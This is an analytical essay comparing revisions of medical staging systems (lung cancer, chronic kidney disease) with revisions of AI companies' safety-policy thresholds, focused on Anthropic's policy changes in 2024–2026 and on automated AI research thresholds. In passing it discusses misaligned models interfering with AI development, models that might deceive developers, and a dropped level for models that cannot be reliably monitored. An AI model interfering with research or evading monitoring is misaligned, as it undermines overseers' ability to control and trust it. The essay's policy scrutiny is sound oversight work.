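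Another solution is to use the original measurements. *Impact of tumour size on axillary involvement and distant dissemination* compared the five-year risk of metastasis in two groups of breast cancer patients from different periods. The risk seemed to differ by 29% when the researchers adjusted for whether each tumour was above or below 3 cm. When they adjusted for each tumour's actual size, the difference shrank to 9% and could have been due to chance.

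### The ninth edition of lung cancer staging

A planned revision also moves patients between stages, but the people making it can measure the effect in advance. The ninth edition of lung cancer staging, published in 2024, is a well-documented example.

According to *The Evolving Concept of Complete Resection in Lung Cancer Surgery*, the second to sixth editions relied on only 5,319 patients, all from North America and all treated with surgery. The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer (IASLC) then took over the revisions and began collecting data from around the world. In *Out With the Old, in With the New*, Rami-Porta, Asamura and Rusch (2025) report that the database for the ninth edition had 124,581 patients from 75 institutions in 25 countries, diagnosed from 2011 to 2019. After exclusions, 87,043 remained.

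The IASLC settled much of its approach before it analysed the data. *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer staging project* (Detterbeck, Nishimura and colleagues, 2022) argued that stages are a shared language, so they must stay "relatively static" and every change needs a good reason. In the two previous editions, separate subcommittees worked out their own methods for each part of the system. For the new edition, according to *Future Perspectives on the TNM Staging for Lung Cancer*, the IASLC set up a subcommittee to agree on common methods first, with special emphasis on validation.

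The main proposal was to split N2, the category for cancer that has reached lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side as the tumour. Doctors divide these nodes into mapped groups called stations. N2a would mean one affected station, and N2b more than one. The committee compared survival in the two groups across tumour categories, regions of the world, cell types and treatments. Patients with N2b had worse survival in each comparison, and also in the database for the eighth edition.

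The committee had twice held back similar proposals. In the seventh and eighth editions, the amount of lymph node involvement predicted survival when pathologists had examined the nodes after surgery, but the committee could not confirm this for stages that doctors assigned before treatment, using scans and biopsies. Waiting was sensible because doctors need the stage to choose a treatment. By the ninth edition, better scans and biopsy methods had made staging before treatment more accurate.

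The committee then had to sort the new combinations of T and N into stages. *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Lung Cancer Staging* (Rami-Porta, Nishimura and colleagues) describes how it compared several possible groupings using data on 76,518 patients. One method was recursive partitioning, in which a computer repeatedly divides patients where their survival differs most. The committee also checked whether survival was similar within each stage, whether it differed between stages, and whether the pattern held across different kinds of patients. It moved four combinations to different stages.

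The committee kept the T categories unchanged because they already separated patients well. It also kept all patients with several distant metastases in stage IVB, although survival was better when the metastases were all in one organ system. It gave that group a separate code, so doctors can record the difference and researchers can study it without changing anyone's stage.

### How the new stages performed elsewhere

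*Validation of IASLC 9th edition TNM classification for lung cancer* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the new edition on 4,029 patients who had surgery at one South Korean hospital. Two surgeons classified every patient under both editions.

| Combination | Eighth edition | Ninth edition | Patients who moved | Share of the old stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1N1 | IIB | IIA | 151 | 26.0% |
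| T1N2a | IIIA | IIB | 52 | 11.5% |
| T2N2b | IIIA | IIIB | 56 | 12.4% |
| T3N2a | IIIB | IIIA | 57 | 61.3% |

In total, 316 patients (8%) changed stage, most of them to a lower one. The effect on stage IIIB would be easy to miss because its total barely changed, from 93 patients under the old edition to 92 under the new one. But 57 patients had left and 56 had joined, so only 36 were in stage IIIB under both editions.

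The new edition separated some stages better. Survival did not differ significantly between stages IIA and IIB under the old edition, but it did under the new one. Overall, prediction barely improved. The concordance index for survival rose from 0.778 to 0.779, which means about one more pair of patients in a thousand was ranked correctly. For recurrence, it rose from 0.765 to 0.769. A large gain was unlikely, since 92% of patients stayed in the same stage and the model already included age, type of surgery and other factors.

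All the patients in this test were Asian and had surgery, so the result may not apply to other patients. *Caucasian validation of downstaging from IIB to IIA in T1N1M0 patients* reports that the share of Asian patients in the IASLC database rose from 44.0% for the eighth edition to 51.4% for the ninth. Survival differs between Asian and white patients with lung cancer, so a boundary that works in one population needs testing in the other.

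Other researchers disagree with particular boundaries. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Validation for revision of the stage IIIA(T1N2) in the forthcoming ninth edition*, found that some patients who had moved down to stage IIB did worse than the rest of that stage and about as well as patients in stage IIIA. They proposed moving this subgroup back. *Validation of the 9th Edition of the TNM Classification* covered 403 patients and found that survival varied most within stage IIIB, so this stage may still be too mixed. These studies are much smaller than the IASLC's, but they tested patients and subgroups that its averages could hide.

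Whether the revision was worth the disruption depends on what people want from it. It forecasts survival barely better than the old edition. Hisao Asamura, one of the surgeons who led the work, told CHEST Physician that the changes were critically important for choosing treatment. That is a stronger argument, because patients with one affected station may need different care from patients with several. But better survival figures alone don't show that the new stages lead to better treatment.

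### Splitting stage 3 kidney disease

The lung cancer committee mostly moved groups between existing stages. In chronic kidney disease, the data suggested that one stage was too broad. Doctors stage the disease mainly by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. A lower rate is worse, and stage 3 covered everyone with a rate from 30 to 59.

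*Nephrology for the people*, an address to Japanese kidney specialists, describes complaints that the old system was too simple and lacked key outcomes. KDIGO, an international organisation that writes kidney guidelines, held a conference in London in October 2009 to discuss the dispute. Researchers then pooled data from many groups of patients to study how GFR and protein in the urine related to death and other outcomes. In 2012 KDIGO split stage 3 at a GFR of 45. *Accuracy of glomerular filtration rate equations for chronic kidney disease patients* gives figures from two earlier studies that support the split.

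| | Stage 3a (GFR 45–59) | Stage 3b (GFR 30–44) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for death, after adjustment | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Kidney failure per 100 patient-years | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Death before kidney failure per 100 patient-years | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The hazard ratios come from a study of more than 1.1 million people. In the other study, people in stage 3b were about twice as likely as those in stage 3a to die or have their kidneys fail over the same period. A single label for both groups therefore hid a large difference in risk.

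Stage 3 also covered most of the patients. *Clinical features and CKD-related quality of life* cites a survey of 47,204 Chinese adults in which 1.6% had stage 3 disease, 0.1% stage 4 and 0.03% stage 5, so more than nine in ten people in these three stages were in stage 3. *Dividing CKD stage 3 into G3a and G3b* found that the boundary at 45 also separated milder from more serious disease among people with IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidneys. Those in stage 3b had more severe damage and lost kidney function sooner than those in stage 3a.

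A more basic objection, that the staging system labels too many people as ill, still applied after the split. Someone with a GFR of 55 went from having stage 3 disease to having stage 3a disease, and so was still labelled as ill. *Re-evaluating the predictive roles of metabolic complications and clinical outcome* warns that the high number of cases may partly reflect overdiagnosis of people who have an abnormal test result but no symptoms. The label can cause them needless worry and specialist referrals.

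Evidence on older patients supports the objection. *Relationship between Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate and Cardiovascular Mortality* reports that among US veterans, a GFR of 40 to 49 was associated with a higher risk of death at every age, but a GFR of 50 to 59 was associated with a higher risk only in people under 65. A 75-year-old with a GFR of 55 may therefore get a diagnosis that does little to predict how long he will live. In 2009 Japan's kidney societies recommended sending patients to a specialist only if their GFR was below 50, partly because most patients had a GFR between 50 and 59. This saves specialists' time, but patients in that range still have the diagnosis.

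Labelling more people as ill also makes the disease look less deadly. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die within five years. If doctors widen the definition to include another 100 people with milder signs, two of whom die in that time, the death rate falls from 10% to 6% even though treatment hasn't improved.

### Rules for revising stages

A committee that moves a boundary should publish its reasons, its evidence and the options it rejected. The IASLC explained both why it split N2 and why it kept the T categories unchanged, so critics such as Wu and colleagues could challenge a specific decision. The committee should also distinguish changes in the definitions from changes in the tests, since either can move patients to a different stage.

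Rating a set of old cases under both versions of a staging system shows how many patients change stage only because the rules changed. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* did this and found that 11.9% of patients changed stage. Survival figures shifted in stages I and II, but not in stages III and IV.

Double rating can also help explain a trend. Suppose 20 of 100 patients were in the high stage last year, and 30 of 100 are this year under a new definition. If researchers apply the old definition to this year's patients and find 22 in the high stage, the new definition accounts for eight of the ten extra cases. The other two come from different patients or better tests. Researchers could separate these causes by ignoring the results of new tests, as Feinstein and colleagues did when they compared their two groups of patients using only the older kinds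 of diagnostic data.

A committee should also test a new boundary on patients from outside the data used to develop it, staging each patient under both the old and new versions. *Evaluation of the 7th and 8th editions of the AJCC/UICC TNM staging* notes that the IASLC developed and checked the eighth edition on the same database of 94,708 cases, and that external validation was still needed. The committee should decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the change, instead of relying on statistical significance.

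Every rating needs a version label. "Stage IIIB" is ambiguous without one, since only 36 of the Korean hospital's patients were in that stage under both editions. It is just as important to keep the underlying measurements. A record that lists a tumour only as T2N2 cannot be converted to the ninth edition, because the patient belongs in stage IIIA if one lymph node station was affected and in stage IIIB if more than one was. An AI company that kept only a model's tier, and not its test results, would have the same problem after the tiers were revised.

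The old series should also continue alongside the new one for a time. This takes little work if a computer can calculate both stages from the same measurements, but more if the old version needs a test that doctors have stopped using. The overlap should last until outcomes are known, which takes at least five years if the outcome is five-year survival. If a committee replaces each version before then, nobody can find out whether any of them worked. The eighth edition of lung cancer staging took effect in January 2018, six years before the ninth appeared, so researchers had time to see how the first patients staged under it fared.

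## How have AI companies changed their tier boundaries?

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while the lung cancer staging system took more than fifty years to reach its ninth edition. Google has published four versions of its framework, and OpenAI has published two. The newest versions appear to be Anthropic's 3.4, OpenAI's 2 and Google's 3.1.

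A company may move a boundary for a good reason, such as a faulty definition or new evidence that the danger begins elsewhere. It may also loosen a boundary because a model is about to cross it and the planned response would be expensive. Outsiders can't see the motive, but they can check whether the change delayed the response and how close a model was to the old boundary at the time.

| Date | Change | Effect on the response | Most likely kind of change |
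|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic: self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Later | Correction |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: no more sixfold safety buffer | Later | Cannot be told |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: two AI research thresholds instead of one | More gradual | Correction |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: two levels instead of four | Little change | Correction |
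| April 2025 | OpenAI: persuasion no longer a tracked category | None under the framework | Cannot be told |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: lower AI research threshold removed | Later | Loosening near a crossing |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: "double" refers to the pace of progress, not productivity | Later than on the other reading | Correction |
| April 2026 | Google: new Tracked levels for less severe harm | Earlier | Tightening |
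| May 2026 | Anthropic: narrower threshold for novel weapons | Later | Correction, after a model met the old wording |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: a constant or slowing pace does not count | Later on one reading | Cannot be told |

AI companies have mostly revised their boundaries by rethinking what the boundaries meant, because they have no data on outcomes like the survival times that led the lung cancer committee to split a category. None of these changes is clearly a response to new evidence about where harm begins.

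### Anthropic's early revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the company's changes. Under the 2023 policy, a model would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards by reaching a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the threshold before it understood the threats well, and that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3.

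This change was probably a correction. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Google and OpenAI also had separate categories for autonomy in their first frameworks and later dropped them. All three companies made similar changes, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was protecting a particular model, although the companies do borrow from each other's frameworks.

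Anthropic measured its sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. It planned to test its models whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and to issue a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the danger threshold. A model that passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be below that threshold.

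Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not good enough to predict its size confidently. On its policy page, Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. But uncertain measurement is normally a reason for a larger buffer, and Anthropic could have kept a cautious cut-off without claiming to know that the buffer was exactly sixfold.

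In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. These changes made the scale finer, as the kidney guidelines did when they split stage 3, but Anthropic had no outcome data to show where the boundary belonged.

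A company can also loosen a tier by weakening the response it requires, without moving its boundary. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier, rather than in the same month it first activated ASL-3.

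### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. In 2026, Version 3.0 removed that pledge and stopped listing the safeguards that models further in the future would need. For many of the stronger measures, Anthropic now makes recommendations for the whole industry and promises less about what it will do alone.

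In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

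In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic removed its R&D-4 research threshold and kept a single one based on its old definition of R&D-5. R&D-4 had required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. The new policy doesn't require this, though it recommends a "strong argument" for the industry as a whole.

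On February 10, Anthropic wrote that ruling out R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it removed R&D-4. This is the clearest loosening in the record, because it raised the capability level that triggers a response just as a model was approaching the old one.

Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, with a report on the risk of sabotage, before it removed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, and Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Removing the threshold loosened the policy, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic did so to release Opus 4.6.

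Some changes came without explanation. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations. They could only guess that Anthropic no longer expected those risks to be catastrophic. Within two months of the change, Anthropic was limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities.

### The novel weapons threshold

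In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons because Mythos Preview and many other models already met a literal reading of the old wording ("significantly help"). To meet the new threshold, a model has to be able to replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

According to the footnotes, the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. With the model, the team could complete the whole process from design to use. Without it, or with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

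The new wording is better in at least one respect, since two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a model replaces a rare expert than on whether its help is "significant". But it is narrower. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing a rare expert is the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might, for instance, make ten ordinary scientists much faster without matching any leading specialist. An assessor could have counted that as significant help under the old wording, but under the new wording it counts only if the team could then do what would otherwise have required the specialist.

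### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic has rewritten its automated research threshold more often than any other threshold. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, specified that it meant the pace of improvement.

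The policy illustrates this with effective compute. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means growing 81-fold in one year. Growing 18-fold, twice the normal factor, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate of progress, because log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

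If computing power still only triples, algorithms would need to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

The gain in researchers' productivity would have to be larger still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments:

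algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much at the start. Because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, she very tentatively estimates that sustaining that pace today takes a gain of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

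Under the same model, the two readings of version 3.0 set very different thresholds. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Since algorithms account for half the progress in the policy's example, the overall pace would rise by only about 20%. In Anthropic's February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had already doubled its users' productivity. On the productivity reading, Anthropic might therefore have had to declare the threshold met on adopting it. The April change corrected a real ambiguity and also ruled out the reading under which an existing model might have met the threshold.

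### Why a constant pace does not count

In July, Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that the threshold would not be met if AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed because new ideas were getting harder to find. The pace of progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help.

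It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues. The table illustrates the two comparisons with invented figures, measured in points of progress per year, and assumes a fastest past pace of 10.

| Situation | Expected pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Compared with no AI help | Compared with fastest past pace | Double on both? |
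|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find, and AI makes up for it | 5 | 10 | 2× | 1× | No |
| AI more than makes up for it | 8 | 16 | 2× | 1.6× | No |
| The company buys far more chips | 20 | 22 | 1.1× | 2.2× | No |
| AI doubles an otherwise steady pace | 10 | 20 | 2× | 2× | Yes |

Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. In the table's top row, AI only offsets a slowdown, so progress will most likely continue at the same pace. This argument is sound if runaway speed is the only danger.

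But AI accounts for half of the progress in the top row. The staff of a company that depends on AI this much may no longer understand much of the work, and a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere with it. Anthropic's planned responses to this threshold include logging all critical development work and looking for concerning behaviour by AI systems. Those measures would be just as useful if the pace of progress stayed constant.

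By raising this threshold, the July revision also postpones other duties. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which can make an outside review compulsory. Crossing it is also a condition for Anthropic's promises to delay development if the company has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the normal pace was 10 points a year until 2024, then rose to 13 for reasons unrelated to AI. Doubling the older pace would mean 20 points a year, and doubling the newer one would mean 26. Anthropic's August report attributed the speed-up of 2025 mainly to factors other than AI, so under version 3.4 some of it could become part of the baseline if it lasted long enough. OpenAI avoids a moving baseline by measuring its Critical level for self-improvement against the pace of 2024. To share the common minimum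 that Anterola and colleagues proposed for automated research, companies would all have to measure the pace from the same starting point.

### Measuring a pace close to the threshold

A model also meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic measures this partly with CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a more capable internal model scored 62.8%. The test leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview already solves reliably, so the scores understate the share of the original problems that the models can solve.

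AI may speed up research long before it can replace all researchers. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the company's argument missed this possibility. Measuring the pace of progress is therefore more urgent than measuring whether AI can replace researchers, and by the summer that pace was very close to the threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's August report expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more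 informative than "less than two".

METR's investigation relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate depends on which models the researchers include. Adding recent internal models to the public ones raised one figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

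That range is too wide to show whether the company is above or below two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models of July 15 had not crossed it. Both views could be right, since METR's investigation ran into October and Anthropic could have crossed the threshold after July 15.

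On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Version 3.4 allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". There is a good case for using forecasts, since waiting for benchmark results would mean acting after the research behind them had finished. But Anthropic has not published which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

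The August report described the doubling as a potential early warning. Anthropic considers the most acute danger to be effective compute growing between a thousand and ten billion times in a year. In the policy's example, where normal growth is 9 times a year, a thousandfold increase is only about three years of normal growth in one year, or three times the normal pace. A warning at twice the normal pace might therefore leave little time to act, especially if Anthropic recognizes the doubling late.

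If governments limit the pace of AI, they will have to solve the same measurement problems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei's company, Anthropic, needed three wordings in less than five months to define a doubling, and it and METR still could not establish from the same data whether the doubling had happened.

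### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025, the company dropped Low and Medium, explaining that they had played no practical part in its process.

The revision also separated a model's rating from its safeguards. Under the old framework, OpenAI could lower a model from High to Medium by adding a filter. Now the model stays at High and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. This correction is useful because a change in tier now gives clearer information about the model. However, the new framework no longer distinguishes Low from Medium, so outsiders get less notice that a model is approaching High.

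OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. It had adopted stricter criteria for tracked risks, requiring among other things that the harm be severe and newly possible, and it planned to address persuasion through its usage policies. In 2024 it had rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion, one level below High, which would have barred the model's release. The rating was close enough to High to raise the suspicion that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid having to withhold a later model, but OpenAI published no evidence that one was about to reach High.

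Five months later, Google added a Critical level for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably did not base either change on evidence alone. They may have disagreed about how bad the harm could be, or about whether a safety framework should address it.

### Google's adjustable alarms

Google's first framework, in May 2024, set critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added the level for manipulation, and version 3.1, in April 2026, added the Tracked levels. Most of these changes added risks to the framework or moved a response earlier. The main exception is that Google merged two misalignment levels into one, which removed the level for a model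 that Google could not reliably monitor.

Google also has a standing rule that lets it raise an alert threshold after a harmless model has triggered it. This is acceptable in principle, because raising the threshold doesn't change the definition of danger. The threshold is an indicator, like the cut-off score on a screening test, and a test that keeps giving false alarms needs a new cut-off.

Google will examine models most closely when they trigger an alert, so it will find false alarms more easily than missed dangers. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50, a model scores 55, and experts find it harmless, so Google raises the threshold to 70. If the next model is dangerous but scores 65, it won't trigger an alert, and Google will lower the threshold only if someone discovers the danger another way. Google could reduce this bias toward higher thresholds by also examining some models that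 score below the threshold, and by publishing each change along with the result that prompted it.

### Corrections or retreats?

Mowshowitz expects companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't.

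Anthropic's record in 2026 fits both predictions. It rewrote its novel weapons threshold after Mythos Preview met the literal wording. It also restricted the same model because of its cyber abilities, although the company's policy had no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz thinks companies have so far made good decisions about what to release. He still wants a much higher bar for rule changes, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule, because companies in a hurry will find reasons not to count a crossing. He would also let companies loosen rules when the evidence is good, since companies that could never loosen rules would avoid making strict ones.

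Williams and Freund, who wrote their assessment for GovAI but speak only for themselves, were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They worried mainly that dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old policy had let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in 2025. Williams and Freund concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. They also valued the new risk reports and safety goals, although Anthropic still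 largely assesses its own work.

They describe another of Anthropic's reasons, which applies to every tier. If crossing a threshold triggers a very burdensome response, the company has an incentive not to declare it crossed. A weaker response could therefore lead to more honest ratings. Consistent with this, Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, when the main planned responses were logging, research and reports, not a pause. However, it made the declaration in a securities filing, where leaving out a known risk can have legal consequences, so the weaker response may not explain it.

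If Anthropic changed the wording in July to avoid ever declaring the threshold met, the attempt failed, because it made that declaration in November. But the change may still have delayed the declaration. The August report, which covered the models in use a week after the revision, placed them below the threshold.

Anthropic has since done more than its policy required. In April, it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This counts against the view that version 3.0 was simply a retreat. It also means that the company's judgement, rather than a prior commitment, determined when the pause began and will determine when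 it ends.

### Rating earlier models again

Anthropic keeps good records of its definitions by the standards of medical revisions. It dates and numbers every version, publishes the old ones, and usually marks the changes and gives reasons. When a medical definition changes, researchers rate earlier cases under the new wording to separate the effect of the revision from real changes in patients. Anthropic's changelog does not include such ratings for earlier models.

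Anthropic has revised an old risk rating in response to new evidence about its safeguards, without moving the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block weapons requests. Anthropic then raised its February rating of known-weapons risk from "very low" to "low".

Outsiders can piece together only part of a comparison between old and new wordings.

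| Models | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Could replace an entry-level researcher: no, but hard to rule out | Could replace all researchers or double the pace: no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, novel weapons | "Significantly help" capable teams: yes, if read literally | Stands in for scarce experts: probably no, since Anthropic rated the later Mythos 5 below this threshold |
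| Models of mid-July 2026, AI research | Could replace an entry-level researcher: no published rating | Could replace all researchers or double the pace: no according to Anthropic, plausibly yes according to METR |

The most useful rating would have been for R&D-4, the threshold Anthropic stopped reporting on. By August, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers thought AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. If Anthropic had kept reporting on R&D-4 alongside its successor, readers might have seen a model cross the old threshold while still below the new one. Instead, Anthropic officially rated its models "below the threshold" for automated research in both February and August, although the models had become much more capable and the threshold had changed twice.
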